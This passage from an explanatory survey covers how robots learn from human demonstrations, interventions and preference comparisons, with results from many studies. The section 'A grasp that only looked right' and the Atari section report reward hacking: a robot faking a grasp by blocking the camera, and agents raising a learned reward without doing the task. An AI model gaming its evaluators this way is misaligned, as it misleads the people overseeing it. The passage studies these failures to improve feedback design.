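A person takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, during which the TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 decisions. This delay caused little trouble because driving towards a ball is the right choice many times in a row, so a score given ten decisions late still applies to the same action. Delay matters more in tasks that involve contact. The memory-card arm can tilt the card with one bad press, and it may already be lifting away by the time a person reacts, in which case the score would penalize the lift instead of the press.

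Judging recordings removes the time pressure but not the danger, because the robot has already acted. Nexi moved at only 7.5 centimetres per second, so it could travel at most 6 centimetres in 0.8 seconds, and its remote had a button to stop it before a collision. Pressing that button is a form of intervention, which the study needed for safety even though it otherwise relied only on assessment. Knox and colleagues also began adapting TAMER so that a robot could signal its intended action and the trainer could punish a harmful one before it happened.

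Practice time is another obstacle. The simulated one-legged robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do backflips needed less than an hour of human judgement. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it also needed about 70 hours of practice, which the simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would take almost three days without a break, and someone would have to stand it up after every fall. To be practical on real hardware, a method therefore has to reduce the number of attempts the robot needs as well as the number of human judgements.

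### A grasp that only looked right

A person judging a robot from video can assess only what the camera shows, even with unlimited time. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was trained from human comparisons to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be grasping the object. The evaluators could not see the gap because a flat image gives few clues about depth.

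Honest judgements can lead to this result. Suppose people cannot distinguish a real grasp from a false one, so they choose each half the time. The reward model then fits their choices best if it gives both the same reward, say 1, and gives an obvious miss 0. If the robot manages a real grasp in 30% of attempts but can place its gripper in front of the object in 95%, its average reward is 0.95 when it aims for the false grasp and 0.30 when it aims for the real one. Training therefore favours the false grasp, although the robot is not trying to deceive anyone. More comparisons from the same camera would not help, because people would keep making the same mistake.

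The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. If people could then pick the real grasp 95% of the time, the fitted rewards would differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The false grasp would now earn no more than a miss, so aiming for the real one would earn 0.30 × 2.9, or about 0.88, and aiming for the false one would earn nothing.

The lines help only with depth. Detecting a tilt hidden behind the gripper would require a second camera or another sensor, and the designer has to know about the blind spot to add one. Nexi's alarm was a similar fix, and its designers added it only after sessions had failed.

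### Learning from fewer comparisons

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the amount of human judgement and agent practice needed to learn from comparisons. It kept the reward model of Christiano and colleagues but changed other parts of the training process.

First, the robot explores before anyone judges it. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps in which the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

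r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer)

The robot receives more reward for reaching a state far from anything in the buffer than for reaching one it has visited many times, so the first clips a person sees show a variety of movements.

Second, PEBBLE reuses old practice through off-policy learning, but the rewards stored with that practice become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early model gave 0.8 for touching the rim of the memory-card slot, and later comparisons lowered this to 0.1. The agent would still learn from the old records in the buffer that touching the rim earns 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, this improved performance considerably, and the early exploration improved it further.

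With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the earlier method did not match its own equivalent trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched learning from the true reward on six simulated manipulation tasks. Choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about helped with the four-legged robot but not with two simpler bodies.

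The researchers also gave feedback themselves, comparing one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each task. They taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the standard reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both. Human judgement clearly helped here, because the standard reward did not account for a flaw that anyone watching would notice. As in earlier demonstrations of this kind, though, the trainers knew the algorithm and decided for themselves whether the result looked right.

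### When real people replace simulated judges

PEBBLE's main results depend on a judge that never makes mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave each simulated judge one human weakness. One judge chose the wrong clip 10% of the time, and another chose at random with probabilities set by the noisy-choice formula. A short-sighted judge gave more weight to the end of a clip, and an event ten steps before the end counted 35% as much as one at the last step. Another judge skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and another called similar clips equal.

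PEBBLE and the older method often performed poorly when the judge could give wrong answers. Letting the judge skip pairs or call them equal did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot it worked better than always forcing a choice. An interface that lets people decline to choose may therefore be more useful than one that always requires an answer.

Real people also differ from simulated judges in ways that are not mistakes. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained agents offline, from a fixed set of recordings, using comparisons its authors made on simulated tasks. Collecting the comparisons took at most 10 minutes of human time for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. The standard reward model scores each step separately and adds up the results. In the paper's alternative, a step's reward can depend on earlier steps, and some steps count more than others. The table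 shows average scores, which for the arm tasks are success rates in percent.

| Simulated tasks | Learning from the true reward | Standard model, human comparisons | Preference Transformer, human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| One- and two-legged locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm moving objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The standard model did much worse than the alternative in the maze, but only slightly worse with the arm. People and the simulated judge often disagreed about the same clips. In the maze, this was sometimes because people considered the robot's direction, which did not affect the simulated judgements. A reward model that scores each step separately can also fail to capture direction. Part of the drop in performance with human feedback therefore came from a model too simple for human judgements, rather than from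 human carelessness.

Human comparisons can be easier to learn from than simulated ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of a reward model and an offline learning algorithm did much worse with simulated judgements than with human ones. Results from a simulated judge therefore do not reliably set a lower or upper limit on what people can teach.

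For manipulation tasks, the difference between using human and simulated comparisons may be small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected comparisons from four people outside robotics for four simulated tasks, including opening a door and a drawer. The average score was 67.2 with their comparisons and 67.6 with simulated ones. On one walking dataset, however, using human comparisons lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8. People may find it easier to see whether a drawer is open than whether a gait is efficient, though the study did not test this explanation.

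### Preferences and success labels on real robots

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) say that the reinforcement learning normally used to learn from comparisons needs too much practice for a real robot. Their method starts from demonstrations of mixed quality, then repeatedly runs the robot, collects comparisons and retrains the policy on all the recordings.

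They also changed the question. People usually have to say which attempt is better overall, which can be hard to answer. When a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate, one attempt may use the spatula and drop the toast, while another delivers it with the gripper's bare fingers. In this method, people name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or care, and choose the better attempt for each one. The reward model takes the name of the quality as an input:

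P(attempt 1 preferred for quality l) = σ(r(attempt 1, l) − r(attempt 2, l))

This is the earlier formula for choosing between two clips, written with the sigmoid function σ and applied to each quality separately, so an attempt can score well for hygiene and badly for speed. The policy learns to reproduce every recorded attempt, good or bad, with its scores as an extra input. When the robot runs, the operator sets that input to high scores.

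The researchers tested a real robot arm on four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. They made 20 attempts per method on each task, and performance averaged 38 percentage points higher than with the next best method. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave about 1,477 judgements, or five per pair, using 41 descriptions. Judging a whole pair took longer than giving a single overall verdict, but each judgement took less time because people could make several from one viewing.

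Success labels alone gave much weaker guidance. In the table task, robots that learned from them put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. Rewarding only perfect attempts left too few examples, and rewarding imperfect ones reinforced the careless handling. People also changed their criteria as the robot improved. When it folded shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all and later whether the cloth was wrinkled.

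The evidence that comparisons help is stronger than the evidence that judging several qualities separately helps. In a simulated task of putting two objects into containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time. A version with the same number of overall verdicts reached 79%, a difference within the margin of error, while the best method based on success labels or demonstrations alone reached 17%. Judging qualities separately mattered more in a second simulated task, where the recordings showed a robot placing a part quickly on the left peg but slowly on the right. The policy combined the two behaviours and placed parts on the right peg faster than in any recording.

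Developers also use preferences to improve *vision-language-action policies*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One way is to estimate from success and failure labels whether each action raised the robot's chance of success, then give the policy this estimate as an extra input during training. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) instead pushes the policy towards the preferred action in a situation and away from the rejected one. This worked better than the extra input on the same preference data, in tests of four tasks for a two-armed robot, including plugging in a USB connector with sub-millimetre precision. Each task had three training runs, each tested with 100 attempts.

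### Models that replace the human scorer

A general reward model can remove the need for a person to judge each new task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. The reward model learned to estimate how far a robot had progressed through a task, whether it had succeeded, and which of two recordings was better.

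The researchers paired successful recordings with failed ones, and recordings of the requested task with recordings of a different task, so no one had to make new comparisons. They also played parts of successful recordings backwards, so that the model would learn to recognise a robot undoing its own progress. When the model learned only to estimate progress from successful recordings, its ranking score on new scenes was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

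This ranking score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the model puts every pair of recordings in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The best earlier model, RoboReward, scored 0.50, which corresponds to 75%. The test set contained 976 recordings from three institutions, and none of the compared models had trained on any of them.

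Liang and colleagues also tested how well the models detected failures on seven tasks. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74, but Robometer's scores varied by task, from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel.

The models then supervised a real robot arm that used π₀, a vision-language-action policy. The reward model scored the robot's progress and determined when an attempt had succeeded. People only had to reset the scene.

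| Success rate | Before training | Trained with RoboReward | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with one stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Task with two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The one-stage result took at most 45 minutes of training. With 20 test attempts, 85% and 55% are 17 and 11 successes, a difference that could be due to chance, but the larger gap on the two-stage task is unlikely to be. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Although this account comes from the developers of a competing model, it shows why average accuracy is an incomplete test, since a robot in training will repeat any behaviour that is wrongly scored as a success.

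Developers can use an existing vision-language model to compare clips instead of training a special reward model. These queries are slow and costly, and the model often gives no preference when two clips look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. It averaged 88.9% success on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the comparison methods. It also learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed mobile robot.

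Avoiding difficult pairs reduces the number of unanswered queries, but the finest distinctions may be the ones that matter. *VLP* (2025), which trained a model to predict preferences for simulated manipulation, warns that wrong labels become more likely in tasks that video and language cannot fully describe, such as complex assembly. Inserting a memory card is similarly difficult to judge, because a card that is nearly in can look the same on camera as one that is fully in, whether a person or a model is judging the video.

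## Combining and comparing the three kinds of feedback

Demonstrations can bring an agent close to success, interventions can show it how to recover from its own mistakes, and assessment lets people judge behaviour that nobody can perform. A designer who combines all three has to decide when people should switch from one kind of feedback to the next, and how long the agent should keep imitating people.

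### The Cycle-of-Learning

Waytowich and colleagues proposed an order based on how people teach one another. A teacher first shows the task, then steps in while the student tries it, and later only comments. Their Cycle-of-Learning has four stages:

1. **Demonstration.** The person performs the task several times. The agent clones the recorded actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the same recordings.
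2. **Intervention.** The agent acts and the person takes over when necessary. The corrections join the demonstrations, and both the policy and the inferred reward function are updated. Each takeover also produces a reward based on the degree of intervention, which starts to train a critic.
3. **Assessment.** The person only gives scores, which adjust the critic, the policy and the reward function.
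4. **Practice.** The agent learns alone from the inferred reward.

Starting with demonstrations and adding interventions and assessments later suits an actor–critic algorithm. Demonstrations can train the actor before there is any reward, and the critic can be trained once interventions and assessments provide a reward.

The proposal includes three possible rules for when to switch from one kind of feedback to another. The simplest is to switch when the agent reaches a set level of performance, or when the person sees that it has stopped improving. Another is to switch when one kind of feedback runs out, for instance because the demonstrator has no more time. The last is to switch once the agent's actions have a higher expected return than the person's.

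In state B of the memory-card example, where the card rests on the rim of the slot, the early policy averages 0.41 and the later one 0.71. An operator whose corrections average 0.60 should therefore stop correcting at some point between the early and later policies, while one who always shifts the card sideways, which is worth 0.80, should continue. This rule adapts to the operator's skill, but it needs accurate value estimates when the critic has seen little data.

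The assessment stage uses human scores as reward in temporal-difference updates, so with a discount factor near 1 it could produce the praise loops described earlier. The original paper reports no experiments, so it does not test whether the earlier stages would prevent these loops.

### Landing a drone

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages on a simulated drone. The drone had to land within half a metre of the centre of a small pad, and its policy chose four joystick commands 10.5 times a second. Four people trained it in three ways: with demonstrations only, with interventions only, and with demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and interventions for the second. In every case the agent learned only by imitating the person's actions, retraining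 as the session went on. The researchers then counted successful landings in 100 unaided attempts.

After 20 training episodes, the combination succeeded in 90.25% of landings, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the figures were 74.75% and 54%. Interventions alone did worst, probably because the agent began with a random policy and took much longer to reach stable flight. The 14-point difference after 20 episodes is only suggestive, because there were four trainers and the difference is about 2.2 times its standard error if the two conditions are treated as independent.

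The combination also required less steering. It used about 1,575 recorded actions, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. That is roughly two and a half minutes of control instead of four, but it doesn't include the time the person had to spend watching the drone during the intervention episodes.

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) added the practice stage in tests first published in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019). The drone now had to land in simulated gusts of wind. It started from five human demonstrations and then practised with an automatic reward of 1/(1 + d²) at the end of each episode, where d was its distance from the centre of the pad. It outperformed behavior cloning from the start and kept improving, while a drone trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations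 almost never landed successfully.

The method trained the actor to do two things at once: choose actions that the critic valued and stay close to the demonstrated ones. A quarter of every training batch came from the demonstrations. Goecks removed parts of this design in a simpler simulated task, landing a spacecraft:

| Training method | Average reward during training |
|---|---|
| Full method | 262 |
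| Full method without initial training on demonstrations | 253 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 153 |
| Cloning only | −49 |
| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57 |
| Full method without the copying term | −106 |

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone, so switching between stages can remove all the benefit of the demonstrations. Each average comes from only three runs, however, and the results for reinforcement learning alone varied enormously between runs. Neither drone test used human scores or an inferred reward. Goecks left human assessment to future work, so these experiments do not test the complete cycle.

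### Demonstrations and corrections in one system

Luo and colleagues combined the three kinds of feedback in a single training run. Their system, HIL-SERL, used a success classifier as the reward, 20 to 30 demonstrations and live corrections to train the memory-card arm described earlier. The operator labels the classifier's training images by pressing a button on the 3D mouse at each success. The memory-card classifier was 97% accurate. The operator's corrections are long at first, become shorter as the robot improves, and eventually stop.

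Each policy for an individual task succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, although threading a belt over pulleys with two arms took 6. Policies trained to copy people, without any reward, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all tasks. For most tasks, these policies were trained using HG-DAgger with similar numbers of demonstrations and corrections.

On the memory card insertion task, copying succeeded 29% of the time and took 8.3 seconds on average, while HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds. Part of the difference in speed comes from discounting, which favours faster insertions.

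To find out which kind of human help mattered, the researchers retrained HIL-SERL with some of that help removed. They used three tasks: inserting the memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel using two robot arms, and flipping an object in a pan.

| Success rate | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither demonstrations nor corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
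| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying people, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |

The first row shows that a reward alone was not enough, because random movement did not lead to success in the time available. The next two rows are good evidence that corrections helped in the two assembly tasks, where even ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not replace them. But no version had corrections without demonstrations, so the table does not show whether an agent could learn from corrections alone.

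The flipping results provide little evidence about corrections. Luo and colleagues describe interventions as difficult and undesirable in that task, so the two versions that reached 100% probably differed mainly in how many demonstrations they had.

The table also cannot show how much the success signal contributed, because all three versions of HIL-SERL kept the classifier. The copying policies come closest to a test without that signal, but they also used a different learning algorithm, so the gap between 29% and 100% reflects the combined effect of the reward and the algorithm.

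Another task did combine demonstrations with direct human assessment. The robot had to knock a block out of a wooden tower with a whip without toppling the tower. Each attempt lasted two seconds, which made live corrections impractical. The robot instead started from 30 demonstrations, and after each attempt a person judged whether it had worked. Training took 10,000 steps at 20 steps per attempt, so the person gave about 500 verdicts. After an hour and a quarter, the robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts, while a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded in 8%.

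### Lower success rates in later comparisons

Other groups have since used HIL-SERL as a baseline and found much lower success rates. The lowest come from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*:

| Success without human help | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95% |
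| Picking up and inserting a plug | 0% | 5% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 0% | 5% | 95% |

These figures come from testing the finished policies in three batches of 20 attempts at each task. They do not directly contradict the original results, because the tasks and the robot were different and the researchers adapted the public code to their own equipment. The researchers also did not compare independent training runs, so a single poor run could explain a low figure.

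HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on every task here, the reverse of the original finding. Training time may be part of the reason. Copying produces some useful behaviour almost immediately, while a critic that receives a reward only at the end of an attempt needs many updates. ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes, and the original HIL-SERL policies took at least an hour. If the baselines trained for about as long as ReF-HIL, HIL-SERL may not have finished learning when it was compared.

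Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found a smaller drop. On another five tasks, HIL-SERL averaged 58% after 81 minutes of training, ranging from 85% on a pressing task to 10% on assembly. Both groups were promoting methods that compete with HIL-SERL, but their results suggest that its perfect scores are hard to reproduce on new tasks and in new laboratories.

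Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to failing attempts that a person rescues, because the final reward is credited to the robot's mistakes as well as the person's correction. Their method treats each takeover as a comparison that favors the person's action over the robot's. If the critic values pressing at 0.90 in state B and shifting at 0.80, the method lowers the learning targets for the bad steps before the takeover by up to 0.10. The average success rate rose to 82.5%.

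ReF-HIL uses all three kinds of feedback to deal with the same problem. Successful demonstrations and takeovers set a minimum for the critic's value estimates, so that it does not undervalue people's actions. Each takeover lowers the values of up to ten preceding robot actions. The operator can also give an assessment by marking a state as unrecoverable, such as a card tilted in the gripper. The state's value then becomes the discounted sum of the penalties for the remaining steps. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, that value is −0.63.

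The researchers also tested how strongly the robot should copy people. ReF-HIL normally lets the policy search freely among actions similar to human ones. When they added a penalty for departing from the reference action within that range, success at routing cables after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, though they ran each version only once. Similarly, in the HIL-SERL experiments, a method that kept pulling the policy towards 200 demonstrations succeeded in 8% of memory-card insertions.

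These results seem to conflict with the spacecraft test, where removing the copying term ruined learning. The difference may depend on the quality of the demonstrations and how well the critic can replace them. Copying protects a policy from a critic that is still unreliable, but in a precise contact task it also makes the policy repeat the operator's clumsy movements. A designer could reduce the copying term as the critic improves, or limit the search to a region around human actions, as ReF-HIL does. That limit can also be too strict, since ReF-HIL fitted the gear in 95% of attempts with the limit and 100% without it.

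### Retraining large robot policies

HIL-SERL trains a separate small network for each task. Training vision-language-action policies requires a method that can update a much bigger network without making it unstable. In *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

In RECAP, people label whether each attempt succeeded, and a value function learns from these labels to estimate how well an attempt is going. RECAP marks an action as positive if its estimated advantage is above a threshold. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with this mark as an extra input. *ExToken* (2026) explains that this is supervised learning, which lets the policy use poor attempts without the usual policy updates of reinforcement learning.

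In state B, the early policy presses 60% of the time, shifts 30% and lifts 10%. Pressing has an advantage of −0.21, shifting +0.39 and lifting +0.09. With a threshold of 0, three-quarters of the positive examples are shifts and one-quarter are lifts. When the operator sets the input to "positive", a policy that has learned these proportions will shift 75% of the time and never press. With a threshold of 0.1, only shifting counts as positive. The process can repeat after the robot has practised with the better policy.

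RECAP marks every human correction as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. This is reasonable when the operator is an expert, but participants in the *Q-OIL* study often made corrections that were no better than the robot's actions. On some of its hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved the failure rate. Those results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much each kind of feedback contributed.

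RECAP collects data and retrains in separate phases. Several methods from 2026 move learning closer to the robot's daily work. RL Token leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small actor–critic on top of it. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) updates the main policy while the robot is working and uses no critic. Its system, TIDE, labels each sequence of actions by whether the person or the robot performed it, instead of by how good it was. The finished policy runs with the label set to "person". An operator confirms each success, and TIDE discards the failed attempts, so assessment decides which data the policy learns from.

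Gu and colleagues compared TIDE with extra demonstrations on four tasks for a two-armed robot. With the same amount of new data and the same number of training steps, TIDE made more progress on every task in 20 unaided attempts. It could also require much less human effort. For inserting a screwdriver bit, the operator controlled the robot for 3.69% of the recorded data, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. A demonstrator would have had to control it the whole time, although TIDE's operator still had to watch.

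The source labels may also help. On that task, TIDE completed 80% of the milestones (32 of 40), compared with 65% (26) without the labels and 67.5% (27) when it learned only from the person's actions. Each version made only 20 attempts, with two milestones per attempt, so the differences could be due to chance. A version that collected the same kind of data first and trained afterwards performed about as well, so the main benefit of updating during the work was getting an improved policy sooner.

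### Comparing types of feedback directly

Studies of complete systems cannot easily show which kind of feedback agents learn more from, because the algorithm usually changes along with the feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by using the same network design to train a reward model on each of six types of simulated feedback. They then trained agents with each model in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

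Ratings were scores from 1 to 10 for short clips, and comparisons identified the better of two clips. A correction became a comparison between the original clip and an expert's improved version. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) had also described this conversion. A demonstration became a comparison in which the expert's behaviour ranked above random behaviour. The last two types applied to groups of similar situations and actions. One gave each group a value, and the other identified the better of two groups.

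The two descriptive types of feedback generally worked best, but demonstrations worked better on a simulated swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback matched the expert's performance. In others, including the swimmer, learned rewards were much worse than the true reward.

The descriptive types had an unusual advantage because the simulation calculated each group's value from the true reward. Few people could give accurate average values for thousands of groups of joint positions and movements. The experiment also gave each type about 10,000 examples, however hard they would be for a person to produce. A person could rate 10,000 clips, though it would be tedious, but nobody could demonstrate running by controlling every joint of a simulated humanoid. Unlike live interventions, which can prevent mistakes, the corrections were made afterwards by replaying a clip with an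 expert in control.

Studies with real people cover only parts of the comparison. The first drone test compared demonstrations with interventions, *Q-OIL* compared corrections with full demonstrations, and Bignold and colleagues compared advice with evaluation. These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be combined to rank the three kinds of feedback.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

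Demonstrations and assessments are easier to combine when each has a separate purpose. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used demonstrations to give an agent a starting policy, which it learned by imitating an expert. An annotator then compared clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and these comparisons trained the reward model used to improve the policy. The agent never saw the game's score. The demonstrations stayed permanently in the replay buffer, and the reward model supplied their missing rewards.

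The experiments covered nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly from a simulated judge that used the game score. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in most games, and in six of them it did so even with the fewest comparisons, about 1,100. One would expect this improvement from adding a reward to imitation.

Demonstrations helped most where the agent had to explore. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, because it never made the discoveries that a judge could have rewarded. In *Q\*bert*, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. A single demonstrated episode was often enough to improve performance clearly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

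The combination did not always help. Demonstrations made the agent worse at *Enduro*, where the expert played relatively badly. In *Private Eye*, comparisons seriously damaged a policy that had learned from demonstrations, unless the system also generated comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. Generating these took no extra human time, because both sets of clips already existed, but it relies on the expert having played better.

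The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, these agents did much worse than those trained while the reward model was still being updated. The new agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward without raising the score. As with the endless *Pong* rallies described earlier, further comparisons could have corrected this. A designer who stops collecting assessments early therefore risks slower progress, and further training can even make a good agent worse.

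### The parallel with language models

Developers of language models also use demonstrations and assessments. Written examples of good answers act as demonstrations, and labels that mark the better of two answers act as assessments. Metz and colleagues describe such labelling as an established way to collect feedback at large scale. It is less clear what counts as an intervention. If a person rewrites an answer after the model has finished it, the rewrite is closer to a demonstration, and the two versions together form a comparison. Stopping the model halfway, changing the text and letting it continue is closer to an intervention, because the model continues from a state that it and the person produced together. When a model runs commands on a computer as an agent, refusing a command before it runs is a block like those in the Atari safety experiments. Developers who train on such refusals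 must choose, as with robots, whether to credit the proposed action or the executed one.
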